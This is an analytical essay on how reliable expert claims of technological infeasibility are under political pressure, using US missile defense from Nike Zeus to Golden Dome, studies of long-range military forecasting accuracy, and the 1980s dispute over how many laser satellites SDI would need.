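# How reliable are expert claims that a technology is infeasible when politics is involved

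## What it means to say a technology cannot work

Governments deciding whether to pay for a weapon that nobody has built often ask scientists and engineers whether it can work, and the answers often conflict. On March 23, 1983, in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), President Ronald Reagan asked the country's scientists for a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Time's *Reagan for the Defense* quoted some of the 52 scientists and security experts he had invited to the White House that evening. David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, said that engineers could now design a defense "which could be fully effective". Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, said "I don't think it can be done." Okwu's *Prominent Physicists Debate Development of Space Weapons* (1983) reported that more than 900 people came to Harvard that November to hear Bethe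 debate the plan with Edward Teller, a longtime advocate of missile defense who had once worked with him on the atomic bomb.

An infeasibility claim, such as Bethe's remark, is an expert's statement that a technology cannot do a particular job, or cannot do it by a particular time or at an acceptable cost. Missile defense has drawn such claims, and equally confident opposite claims, since the late 1950s.

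### Missile defense in outline

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket with a range of more than 5,500 km that carries one or more nuclear warheads through space. One fired from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes, and their bright exhaust makes the missile easy to see. A hit then destroys every warhead aboard, but the interceptor has to start from close by. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives the defender more time, but with no air to slow it, a lightweight decoy follows the same path as the warhead. In the terminal phase, the warhead falls back through the atmosphere in under a minute. Air resistance strips away the light decoys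 only in the last ten seconds or so, so a terminal defense can protect a city or a base but not a country.

American programs have worked on all three phases, and nearly every program had a different job. Nike Zeus, in the late 1950s, was an Army project to stop Soviet ICBMs with interceptors that carried nuclear warheads of their own. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, follows it through a successor, Nike-X, to Sentinel, which the government announced in 1967 as a thin shield for the whole country against China's first ICBMs. Two years later a new administration turned Sentinel into Safeguard, whose only task was to protect American missile silos. The Army opened one Safeguard site, at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months because of its cost and doubts about its performance against a large attack. (Steven Pifer, writing for Brookings in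 2015, dates the closure to 1974.)

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", aimed to protect the entire population. It began with lasers and particle beams and later favored hit-to-kill weapons, which destroy a missile by colliding with it. John Correll's *They Called It Star Wars* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2012) describes its best-known design, Brilliant Pebbles, as perhaps several thousand small satellites, each with one interceptor of about 20 pounds. President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping 200 warheads or fewer, and the Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had restricted both superpowers to small defenses since 1972. The United States left it in 2002 and soon began installing the current Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with interceptors in Alaska and California. Pifer estimated that it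 could stop a couple of dozen warheads at most.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defense against every kind of missile attack by any adversary, now called Golden Dome. The program revives interceptors in orbit, and Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) traces its orbital data centers to Brilliant Pebbles. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described its stages in September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due by 2028, covers attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on national leaders, and the second, due by 2035, depends on "next-generation technologies".

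### Five claims in the same words

An expert who says a missile defense "cannot work" may mean any of five things, and different evidence would disprove each one.

A physics claim is a claim that the technology would break a physical law. For example, no ground-based interceptor with a speed of 5 km per second can reach a boosting missile 2,000 km away if the missile burns for four minutes and the defender needs one minute to detect it and fire. The interceptor then has three minutes to fly and covers at most 900 km. The arithmetic is sound, but a premise may be wrong. The missile may burn for longer, or the interceptor may be faster or already in orbit overhead. A physics claim therefore rules out a design only under stated conditions, and speakers tend to leave those conditions out. In Lin's view, the laws of physics are rarely the obstacle to a new weapon, and engineering practice and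 economics more often are.

A design claim is the weaker claim that no known design does the job, as when a skeptic in the early 1980s said that nobody could build a laser that could destroy a missile in its boost phase. One working prototype is enough to refute it. The Airborne Laser, a chemical laser aboard a modified Boeing 747, eventually did so by shooting down a ballistic missile during its boost phase in a demonstration.

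An expert who makes a claim about schedule or price accepts that the technology is possible but denies that anyone can build it by a given date or for a given sum. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system able to carry out Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Orbital interceptors account for most of that, since 7,800 satellites would be needed to engage just ten missiles launched almost together, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years. A system that did the same job for that sum would refute the CBO, but it is not clear that the two figures are for the same job. Guetlein says that outside estimators do not understand his design, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it.

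A countermeasure claim holds that an opponent can defeat a system with a cheap step. The standard example is a missile that releases decoys along with its warhead, so that a midcourse interceptor cannot tell which object to hit. To refute the claim, the defender would have to succeed in tests against the countermeasures the opponent can field, or show that they cost the opponent more than they cost the defense. Even then, the opponent can respond again. The physicist and weapons director Herbert York called forgetting this the "fallacy of the last move". American officials made this mistake around 1970, when they expected to keep a long lead in missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The Soviet Union soon had its own, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads.

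Finally, a worth claim is a claim that a technology is not worth having even if it works. Defense Secretary Robert Gates objected to the Airborne Laser on this ground because the Air Force would have had to keep a fleet of 747s circling slowly inside enemy airspace to use it. A test result alone cannot refute a worth claim, because the claim depends on what else the money could buy and what the government wants. Experience can still refute it. Government auditors criticized GPS in 1977 because its future users had not formally established a need for it, but nearly every American military vehicle and aircraft now relies on it.

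People rarely keep these claims apart. Bethe said he did not think a missile defense could be done, then immediately added that success would be worse, because it would produce "a star war". In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) similarly argued that the program was unlikely ever to protect the whole nation and would expand the arms race anyway. Both claims may well be true, but someone who thinks a weapon harmful has a reason to hope that it is impossible, so the design claim needs its own evidence. Supporters also mixed desirability with feasibility. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, argued in 1983 that the goal was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions to any problems".

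### Scoring a claim

Scoring a claim requires recording who made it, when, which task it was about, what deadline it gave, and what happened. A claim missing any of these can't be scored. The table records them for six statements about missile defense, three hopeful and three doubtful.

| Speaker and year | Task | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Morse, Army research director, 1961 (in Lin) | Nike Zeus can be operable | "the next decade" | Missed. The first site opened in 1975, with later interceptors |
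| Hans Bethe, 1983 (in Time) | Reagan's defense against nuclear missiles | None | No such defense exists, but the claim never falls due |
| Caspar Weinberger, in retrospect (in the Air & Space Forces Association history) | First phase of SDI, given adequate funding | 1993 | No score. Congress did not provide the funding he wanted |
| Steven Pifer, 2015 (Brookings) | No breakthrough that gives defense the advantage over offense | 2030 to 2035 | Correct so far |
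| American Physical Society panel, 2025 | American defenses stay weak against even a few North Korean ICBMs | 15 years | Open |
| Donald Trump, May 2025 | Golden Dome operational for $175 billion | End of his term, January 2029 | Open, with a higher price |

Even the entries with dates are open to dispute. The physicists' panel first published its study in 2022 and revised it in 2025, so its 15 years could end in 2037 or 2040. It also set no number for what would count as a "low" capability. Trump's promise, reported in Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle* (2025), has a clear deadline, but the task has narrowed since he made it. If Guetlein completes the first stage on time, the administration could call Golden Dome operational, although that stage does much less than the original order required. The standard of success, meaning what the technology must achieve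 to count as working, has to be fixed before the outcome is known.

"Not yet" is hard to score because it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. According to The Scientist, a panel of physicists in the 1980s reviewed the beam weapons that SDI was developing and found too little progress to judge whether they could ever form part of a working defense. That was probably the right answer, but it could not be tested by checking whether a laser shield existed ten years later. "Not within ten years" is much easier to score because a working shield within that time would prove it wrong.

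Whether a forecast looks right also depends on when it is checked. A commission warned Congress in 1998 that North Korea and Iran could each have an ICBM within five years of deciding to build one. In 2015 Pifer cited this as a threat that had developed more slowly than expected, since North Korea's longest-range test had reached 1,300 km. In 2025 the American Physical Society panel estimated that North Korea probably had more than a dozen ICBMs able to strike at least part of the continental United States. Neither assessment shows whether the commission was right, because its five years began with North Korea's decision to build an ICBM, and outsiders do not know when that was.

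A government's decision to cancel a program does not settle whether the technology could work. The Navy gave up its rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million. By then its engineers had run into rapid barrel wear, a slow rate of fire and ships with too little electrical power, so the cancellation is fair evidence against the weapon, or at least against that design. The evidence is less clear for Brilliant Pebbles, the space-based interceptors planned under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Correll attributes the end of SDI in its original form mainly to the end of the Cold War, while Pifer maintains that the research never produced technology mature enough to deploy. Both accounts are consistent with the fact that Brilliant Pebbles was never deployed.

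Golden Dome could end in the same uncertainty. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported in November that a Republican-led Senate committee had cut the program's request and warned that the way the administration was funding it threatened its success. The program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that week that work was continuing on money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). If the deadline passes without a working system, supporters can blame Congress, as Weinberger did.

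### Experts with a stake

Most people who know enough to make these claims have a stake in them. A sponsor is a person or body that runs, funds or sells the technology and gains if it goes ahead. General James Abrahamson, the director of SDI, was a sponsor when he said that "we can do just about anything, technically". A critic is an expert who argues publicly against the technology or the policy it serves, whether or not the technical argument is right. Critics also organize and spend money. In 1985 the Union of Concerned Scientists ran a $90,000 campaign against SDI that included television commercials, according to *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* in *Physics Today*.

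An expert's stake can come from political alignment or institutional incentive. Political alignment is the expert's prior position on the policy the technology would serve, or on the government promoting it. Institutional incentive is what the expert's employer, funder or service gains or loses from a technical verdict. The two can conflict, as for a physicist at a weapons laboratory who dislikes the president's policy. The American Physical Society's panel had a co-chair from the Union of Concerned Scientists and a member from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but also members from the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, which design nuclear weapons. This mixture makes the panel's verdict harder to dismiss as one camp's opinion, though it does not prove the panel was neutral.

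A stake in the outcome can distort an expert's judgment with or without the expert's knowledge. In motivated reasoning, people ask for less evidence for conclusions they want than for conclusions they don't want, usually without noticing. In a description Lin borrows, they ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome news and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome news. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate distortion of a forecast to win approval or money. A program manager who calls a failed test an anomaly may sincerely think so, or may know that the fault is serious and fear for the budget. The public statement is the same either way, so, as Lin notes, the effect on the institution may be the same too. Private memos that contradict the public line would show that the distortion was deliberate, but outsiders seldom see them while the decision is still open.

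Experts with similar stakes now disagree about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and whether anyone can align them. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is checking.

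## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Measuring how much a stake in the outcome biases experts requires knowing how often experts are right about future technology in general. Few people have checked. Most published tests cover forecasts three to five years ahead, but a major American weapon can take two decades to go from concept to first unit.

### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

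The closest thing to a base rate for weapons forecasts comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, who were chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army planning project, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, and a thriller by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti excluded naval and air warfare, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and anything too vague to check, which left 81 statements. A typical one is "A mortar round will be precision guided".

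Ten senior Army scientists, all civilians with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience, then used public information to score each statement independently from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any developed country had built such a system and qualified it through tests, a company had one on sale, or somebody was using one, even experimentally. No army had to rely on the system or have used it successfully in combat. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before they buy, so a count of purchases would measure politics as well as technology. Where the scores differed, they used the prevailing one, giving extra weight to the scientists who knew the field best.

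The forecasts averaged 0.76 overall. Those about information technologies (sensors, command networks, cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, and those about physical technologies (guns, missiles, armor, vehicles) averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap this wide would turn up by chance less than 4 percent of the time. Weapons that fire at a target in plain view did worst, at 0.50. Missile interceptors, lasers and rail guns are physical technologies, so 0.65 is the more relevant figure for them.

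Kott and Perconti also reported a more generous figure, that research had made significant progress and was still under way for 89 percent of the statements. That standard is too loose to be very useful. Reagan's missile shield would meet it, because research on missile defense has advanced and has never stopped.

Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, put the accuracy of long-range forecasts at "76% or better" and recommended such forecasts to the alliance's research managers. Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, a paper in the same series, judged the evidence behind NATO's forecasting inadequate, at least for land warfare, the field most of the 81 statements come from. He and Kott could both be right, because his criticism concerns data on how land wars go, and a weapon can arrive on schedule without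 mattering much in the war that follows.

### What the 76 percent leaves out

Before scoring, Kott and Perconti deleted the forecasters' caveats. If a writer had said that a technology might be available by 2020 provided research went well, they recorded that it would be available. Forecasters who had only called a technology possible therefore got full credit if it arrived and were marked wrong if it didn't. The 0.76 measures how often the listed technologies became available. It is only weak evidence of how well the forecasters judged the odds, which O'Hanlon, for one, had discussed at length.

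Some of the forecasts were also easy, such as the 1990s forecast that "computers will be widely used on the battlefield." O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, conceded that it was almost too grandiose to call his own statements about ships and aircraft predictions, because engineers were already designing or prototyping much of the 2020 arsenal in 2000. Nobody asked ordinary officers or engineers in the 1990s to guess at the same list, so there is no baseline for judging how much skill the 0.76 reflects.

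The assessors worked for the Army, and Kott and Perconti ran a laboratory with a budget of more than $1 billion a year. Their finding that long-range forecasts can guide research spending is convenient for a research laboratory. I see no evidence that this interest changed any score, but it could have. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that the assessors had to guess what brief and vague statements meant, and generous guesses raise the average score.

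They thought a more serious gap was that they had not counted technologies that appeared by 2020 but that no one on their list had predicted. O'Hanlon thinks the most consequential development of those two decades may have been the exposure of computerized weapons to cyberattack, which he failed to foresee.

### Why other studies found lower scores

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found much lower accuracy. About 38 percent of forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14 percent of those that looked 11 years or more ahead. But their test was harder. Each forecast named a year, and the event had to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's time span on either side of that year. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a guided mortar round for 2020. The span is 25 years, so the round would have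 to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it appeared in 2003, Fye and colleagues would record a failure and Kott and Perconti a complete success. If it appeared in 2024, the verdicts would be reversed.

Some of the technologies in the other 86 percent did arrive, but earlier or later than forecast. The 14 percent also covers a different kind of forecast from Kott and Perconti's list, because Fye and colleagues excluded predictions that looked more than 20 years ahead as outliers. Kott and Perconti did not rescore their list by the stricter rule, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two results comes from the rule and how much from the forecasts.

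Fye and colleagues did find that methods relying on expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while methods that extended numerical trends were the most accurate about dates. Experts are apparently better at judging whether something will happen than when, which matters for infeasibility claims. Kott found one such numerical trend in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019). The energy that direct-fire weapons, from the longbow to the tank, can deliver for their weight doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and has doubled about every 15 years since. A trend like this can predict when weapons will become more powerful, but not whether an enemy will find a way around them.

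The forecasts behind these percentages are also a selected group. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related study that Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, completed for the Pentagon in 2012. Her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them.

The oldest well-studied list dates from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute named 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight grade the forecasts on a five-point scale. About 45 percent received an average grade of at least "okay". The figure was about 80 percent in computers and communication, and no higher than 50 percent in any other field. Albright attributes the difference to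 computing power already getting steadily cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that the trend would continue.

The panel rated "inexpensive and reasonably effective" ground-based missile defense among the four worst of the hundred forecasts, along with human hibernation. Kahn also argued publicly for an American missile defense in the late 1960s, so this technical forecast came from someone who had taken a side in the dispute. However, he was too confident in general. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. The natural reading is that they expected about twice as many successes as they got.

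### Forecasts that something will not exist

Nearly all of these forecasts are that something will exist, and experts who predict arrivals well may not be as good at predicting non-arrivals. Only a small study of mental health care offers an even mix. In 1981 its panel predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not. Frederick Parente and Janet Anderson-Parente checked in 2011 and found 13 of the 18 predictions correct, or 72 percent. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, checked 31 scenarios that therapists had considered in 1987. About 80 percent of the predictions were right, and the errors were more often developments that the therapists had expected but that never came. This suggests that experts more often predict developments that don't happen than rule out ones that do, though the pattern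 may not hold for technologies that an adversary is trying to defeat.

The five negative statements in Kott and Perconti's list all come from O'Hanlon, and Kott and Perconti do not score them separately. The table compares each statement with the state of the technology in 2020, first by Kott and Perconti's rule, under which one example anywhere is enough, and then by the stricter test of whether major armies had the technology as standard equipment.

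| O'Hanlon's forecast for 2020 | The position by 2020 | One example anywhere | Normal equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laser weapons on ground or air platforms | Russia had a truck-borne laser, Peresvet, on duty, and a Chinese firm was marketing another | Wrong | Right |
| No electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms | Test guns on land and one on a Chinese ship, none on a vehicle or aircraft | Right | Right |
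| No battery-driven battlefield vehicles | Small bomb-disposal robots ran on batteries, but tanks and troop carriers did not | Wrong | Right for crewed vehicles |
| Networks unable to distribute imagery on the battlefield | American ground troops had been watching live drone video since the early 2000s | Wrong | Wrong |
| Tanks no lighter than in the 1990s | The American Abrams had grown to more than 70 short tons, but Japan's newest tank was lighter than its predecessor | Doubtful | Right |

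O'Hanlon got one or two out of five right by the first test and four by the second. The rule that produced the 0.76 counts a technology as existing if any country has a single specimen, so it favors predictions that a technology will exist over predictions that it won't. The 0.76 is therefore not the chance that an infeasibility claim is wrong, or the chance that it is right.

The list includes opposing forecasts about two weapons. Peters and the magazine article predicted an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft, and Peters also predicted an electromagnetic gun on a flying gunship. O'Hanlon rejected both predictions, and he was completely right about the gun.

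O'Hanlon also graded himself on a broader set of predictions. In 2000 he sorted 29 kinds of military technology by how fast he expected them to improve. He forecast revolutionary change in two (computer hardware and software), high change in eight, and moderate change in 19. In 2018 he kept both revolutionary ratings and 17 of the 19 moderate ones, but none of the eight high ones. Seven of those had moved more slowly than he expected, and robotics had moved faster. His more pessimistic forecasts, of moderate change, held up much better than his forecasts of high change. However, people tend to grade their own work leniently, and "moderate" is a safe guess for most technologies in most decades.

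O'Hanlon also had a policy to defend, but he was right about the engineering. In the 1990s some defense analysts argued that a "revolution in military affairs" was under way and that the United States should cut its overseas presence and its forces to pay for new weapons. O'Hanlon wrote his book largely to argue against them. They expected light, fast vehicles with good sensors to replace heavy tanks, but he found nothing in engine or armor trends to support this. The Army tried something similar in its Future Combat Systems program, which it gave up in 2009. Kott, then still chief scientist of the Army's own laboratory, wrote in 2019 that planners should have predicted in the 1990s that the necessary technology was decades away.

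Few predictions that a technology is infeasible are on record, perhaps because of who writes forecasts. Lin attributes military insiders' optimism partly to rivalry between the services and a "can-do" culture, and people in that setting have little reason to publish predictions of failure.

### The famous failed denials

Most people who distrust infeasibility claims have a few stories in mind. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and within weeks Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 he ran the first reactor. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later.

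The philosopher Toby Ord uses these stories in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival, to argue against putting much trust in confident denials by leading authorities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, used the same cases in a 2017 essay to argue that people should not expect a clear warning before human-level AI arrives. Michael Aird, who largely agrees with both of them about AI, replied that the cases are less clear-cut than they look.

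Rutherford's denial set Szilard thinking, and so helped to bring about its own refutation. It was also narrower than the legend suggests. Rutherford was speaking of the experiments of the time, in which physicists fired particles at atoms and spent far more energy than they got back. He was right about that method but wrong to extend his claim to every other way of releasing atomic energy. Ord notes that Rutherford may also have been deliberately playing the idea down, in which case his statement tells us little about what he believed.

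Fermi called the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction "remote", but when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said about ten percent. A single case cannot show that this estimate was bad. It does show that he communicated it badly, which can mislead a government just as a bad estimate would, because a minister who hears "remote" will not prepare for a one-in-ten chance.

The Wright story comes from Wright himself, who told it in a 1908 speech. He was recalling a private remark he had made after a discouraging season with gliders, and it made the story of his success better. If he meant it, the remark was a statement against interest, one that hurt his own cause, and it was still badly wrong.

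Aird also objects that Ord and Yudkowsky, who wanted to show that experts make mistakes, drew on cases already famous as mistakes. Whether experts are right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent, a search of the whole history of technology will find three or four cases where they wrongly called something infeasible, so finding them is only weak evidence of how reliable experts are. Some of the material is also doubtful. Aird looked up two quotations from a popular list of eminent people who declared flight impossible. He could trace one, but the other seemed to circulate only on pages of inspirational quotations. Kott's own list of bad predictions includes the president of IBM expecting a world market for five computers, though Kott writes only that the president "is said to" have predicted it.

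I think Aird is right about frequency, but the stories still show that the best-placed person in the world can be wrong about a technology only a few years away. Powered flight and nuclear energy would be on almost anyone's list of the hundred most important inventions. Even if the other 98 had surprised nobody, the failure rate would be two percent among the inventions governments most need to foresee.

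### Amara's law

Roy Amara, an American engineer who led the Institute for the Future, is credited with the rule that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. People often quote the rule against skeptics. If it were reliable, a claim that a technology will not work within ten years would deserve more trust than a claim that it will never matter.

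The evidence is thin for Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling went back to the contributors to a 1969 forecast and found that they now thought it over-optimistic, which fits the first half of the law. Kahn and Wiener's list does not fit the second half, because more than half of their innovations had still not arrived after 33 years. The failures, such as digging mines with nuclear explosives, were overestimates in the long run.

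Counts of this kind cannot settle the question, because Amara's claim was about the effects of technologies and the studies mostly record whether a technology appeared. An underestimated technology may also be missing from the list, as cyberattack was missing from O'Hanlon's. His ratings come closer to a test because he was judging the size of a change. Over 18 years he had to lower seven ratings and raise three, so he overestimated more often than he underestimated. His big underestimate was robotics. He had looked at each technology separately and did not foresee that cheap computers, small sensors and a war would together put armed drones into routine use.

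Amara's law probably feels true because of the examples people remember. People easily recall that the internet disappointed investors around 2000 and then had far-reaching effects, but hardly anyone thinks about the technologies that disappointed people in 1967 and continued to do so. Amara also did not say how long the "short run" and "long run" are, so a supporter of the law can always answer that a technology that has failed so far needs more time.

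## Choosing the standard of success: the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1984 Robert Jastrow, the physicist who had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, tried to find out why equally distinguished experts disagreed about Reagan's missile shield. The Defense Department's consultants saw no fundamental obstacle to it, while a panel of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) called an effective defense "unattainable". Jastrow concluded that the critics had miscalculated and said so that December in the magazine *Commentary*. The Reagan Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025), a file of White House papers, contains the article and some of the replies to it. Jastrow had found real errors, but the two sides also expected the shield to do different things, so correcting the calculations alone could not have settled the argument.

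### What the shield had to do

In his *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* on March 23, 1983, Reagan set the goal of "eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles" and warned that success might not come before the end of the century. Lakoff and York (1989) recount in *A Shield in Space* that he had not consulted his cabinet, and that he later insisted he meant to protect people, not just missile launchers.

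In March 1984 a Union of Concerned Scientists panel judged SDI by the administration's own standard, Defense Secretary Weinberger's promise of a "thoroughly reliable and total" defense. Success therefore meant protecting American society "against the full weight of a Soviet nuclear attack". The panel, whose report The New York Review of Books excerpted, concluded that nobody could do this if the Soviet Union exploited the weaknesses of the proposed designs.

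A month later, Carter (1984) assessed the same technologies for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*. Ashton Carter, a physicist and former Pentagon analyst who later became defense secretary, had full access to the classified studies. He judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". He distinguished this from the prospects for "a modest, less-than-perfect level of performance", which some experts thought would have strategic value.

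The SDI Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the program, changed its own goal. In August 1987 it won approval to develop a first phase with up to 2,000 interceptors on the ground and 4,000 in space. One formal requirement was to stop half of the 308 SS-18s, the largest Soviet missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Star Wars After 10 Years* (1993). The Federation opposed the program, but stopping half of these missiles is far from "total" defense.

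Jastrow's own calculation shows how much the choice of goal matters. He imagined three layers of defense, each stopping 80 percent of the warheads that reach it. One warhead in five would get through the first layer, one in 25 through the first two, and one in 125 through all three, making the shield 99.2 percent effective. The Soviet missile force then carried about 9,000 warheads, so about 72 would get through. That would be an excellent result if the goal were to save enough American missiles to strike back, but the country would still lose many cities, since Bethe and colleagues estimated that a handful of warheads could devastate a large metropolitan area. The 99.2 percent figure is also optimistic because it assumes that the layers fail independently. Decoys that confused one layer might confuse the next, and all three might depend on the same computers.

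The critics hardly disputed the engineering of the smaller job, protecting missile silos. Bethe and colleagues accepted that even a quite leaky defense could do it, and the UCS authors told *Commentary* that it was the one version of SDI that made technical sense. They thought it unnecessary, which is a claim about its worth. Some of the government's own experts shared the critics' doubts about the larger job. Major General John Toomay, deputy chairman of the Pentagon's technical panel, said its members tended to be pessimistic about meeting the objectives but thought the research well worth doing. He likened this to the difference between the horse you bet on and "the sentimental favorite".

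Critics could fairly say that they had not invented the impossible standard, since Reagan and Weinberger publicly restated it in December 1984 and ruled out settling for a defense of missile silos. But a technology is easier to reject when it is judged by its most demanding goal, and the public heard that "Star Wars cannot work" without hearing that the claim depended on that standard.

### Counting the lasers

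The best-known technical dispute of the period was over how many laser satellites the boost-phase layer would need. Carter showed his calculation in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. To find the number of lasers needed in orbit, he multiplied the number of missiles by the seconds a laser spends on each one, divided by the seconds available, and multiplied the result by the number of lasers that must be in orbit for each one in a position to shoot.

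Carter assumed a 20-megawatt chemical laser, powered by a reaction between hydrogen and fluorine, and a mirror 10 meters wide. Because any beam spreads with distance, this one would make a spot 1.3 meters across at a range of 4,000 km, delivering about 1.5 kilowatts per square centimeter. Carter took 10 kilojoules per square centimeter as the dose that ruptures a missile's skin, so the laser would need 6.6 seconds. At 2,000 km, which he used as the average range, the spot would have a quarter of the area, and 1.7 seconds would be enough.

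Carter based the time available on the American MX missile, which burns for three minutes. He subtracted 30 seconds for confirming the attack and waiting for the missiles to climb through the lower atmosphere. One laser could destroy about 90 missiles in the remaining 150 seconds. The Soviet Union had 1,400, so about 15 lasers had to be within range.

But because satellites move relative to the ground, Carter needed 32 positions in orbit to keep a laser within 4,000 km of every Soviet missile field at all times. Only about three of the 32 would be useful at any moment, a ratio of about 10.7 to one that he called the absentee ratio. Keeping 15 lasers in range therefore required about 160 in orbit. He then changed one assumption at a time.

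| Assumption changed | Lasers needed, by Carter's estimate |
|---|---|
| None (1,400 missiles that burn for three minutes) | 160 |
| 2,800 missiles | 320 |
| All 1,400 missiles in one region | 500 |
| Missiles shielded and spinning, so that they absorb six times the dose | 960 |
| Missiles that burn out in about a minute or less | 800 to 1,600 |
| Missiles that burn for five minutes, like the SS-18 | 90 |
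| Lasers 100 times brighter | 20 to 30 |

The highest answer is up to 80 times the lowest, and every row is consistent with the laws of physics. The changes also compound, so missiles that were both shielded and fast-burning would require between 4,800 and 9,600 lasers. Carter warned readers to attach no significance to the precise numbers, because the lasers existed only on paper. The calculation also left out aiming time, misses and attacks on the satellites, all of which would raise the total.

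In the early 1980s the Pentagon's research agency gave a smaller estimate for a vaguer goal. It estimated that 24 chemical lasers in low orbit could "significantly blunt" a Soviet attack, according to an article in another Reagan Library (2025) file. That estimate can't be compared with Carter's 160 without knowing how many warheads could still land in a "significantly blunted" attack.

### The critics' shrinking estimate

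The UCS panel's first estimate was 2,400 satellites. Within weeks a spokesman lowered the number to 800 in testimony to Congress, and the panel's book later that year lowered it to 300. By 1985 Richard Garwin, a physicist on the panel, had arrived at an estimate of 79, as Jastrow pointed out in his letter to Physics Today, *Making nuclear weapons obsolete*. Computer studies at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave 90.

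Jastrow explained the first two corrections. The panel had placed every Soviet missile at a single point, although the fields stretched across about 5,000 miles, and it had overlooked that satellites closer to their targets would destroy them faster. With both mistakes included, Carter's formula gives about 2,000 lasers, close to the UCS panel's first figure. Placing all the missiles at one point leaves only one of his 32 positions in range at a time, and assuming every shot is at maximum range makes each kill take 6.6 seconds.

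At Jastrow's price of $1 billion or more per satellite, the corrections lowered the estimated cost from trillions of dollars to perhaps $100 billion. He was right that this changed the argument about cost and that the critics had not made the change clear. The UCS authors replied that they had publicly corrected the figures within five weeks. Months later, though, the magazine *Science 84* still reported that the defense needed 2,400 laser stations.

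The description of the missile fields was mistaken, but the Soviet Union could have chosen to make it true. Carter estimated that 1,400 new small missiles, all in one region, would cost about $21 billion. He calculated that the United States would need some 500 more lasers to counter them, which would cost $500 billion at Jastrow's price.

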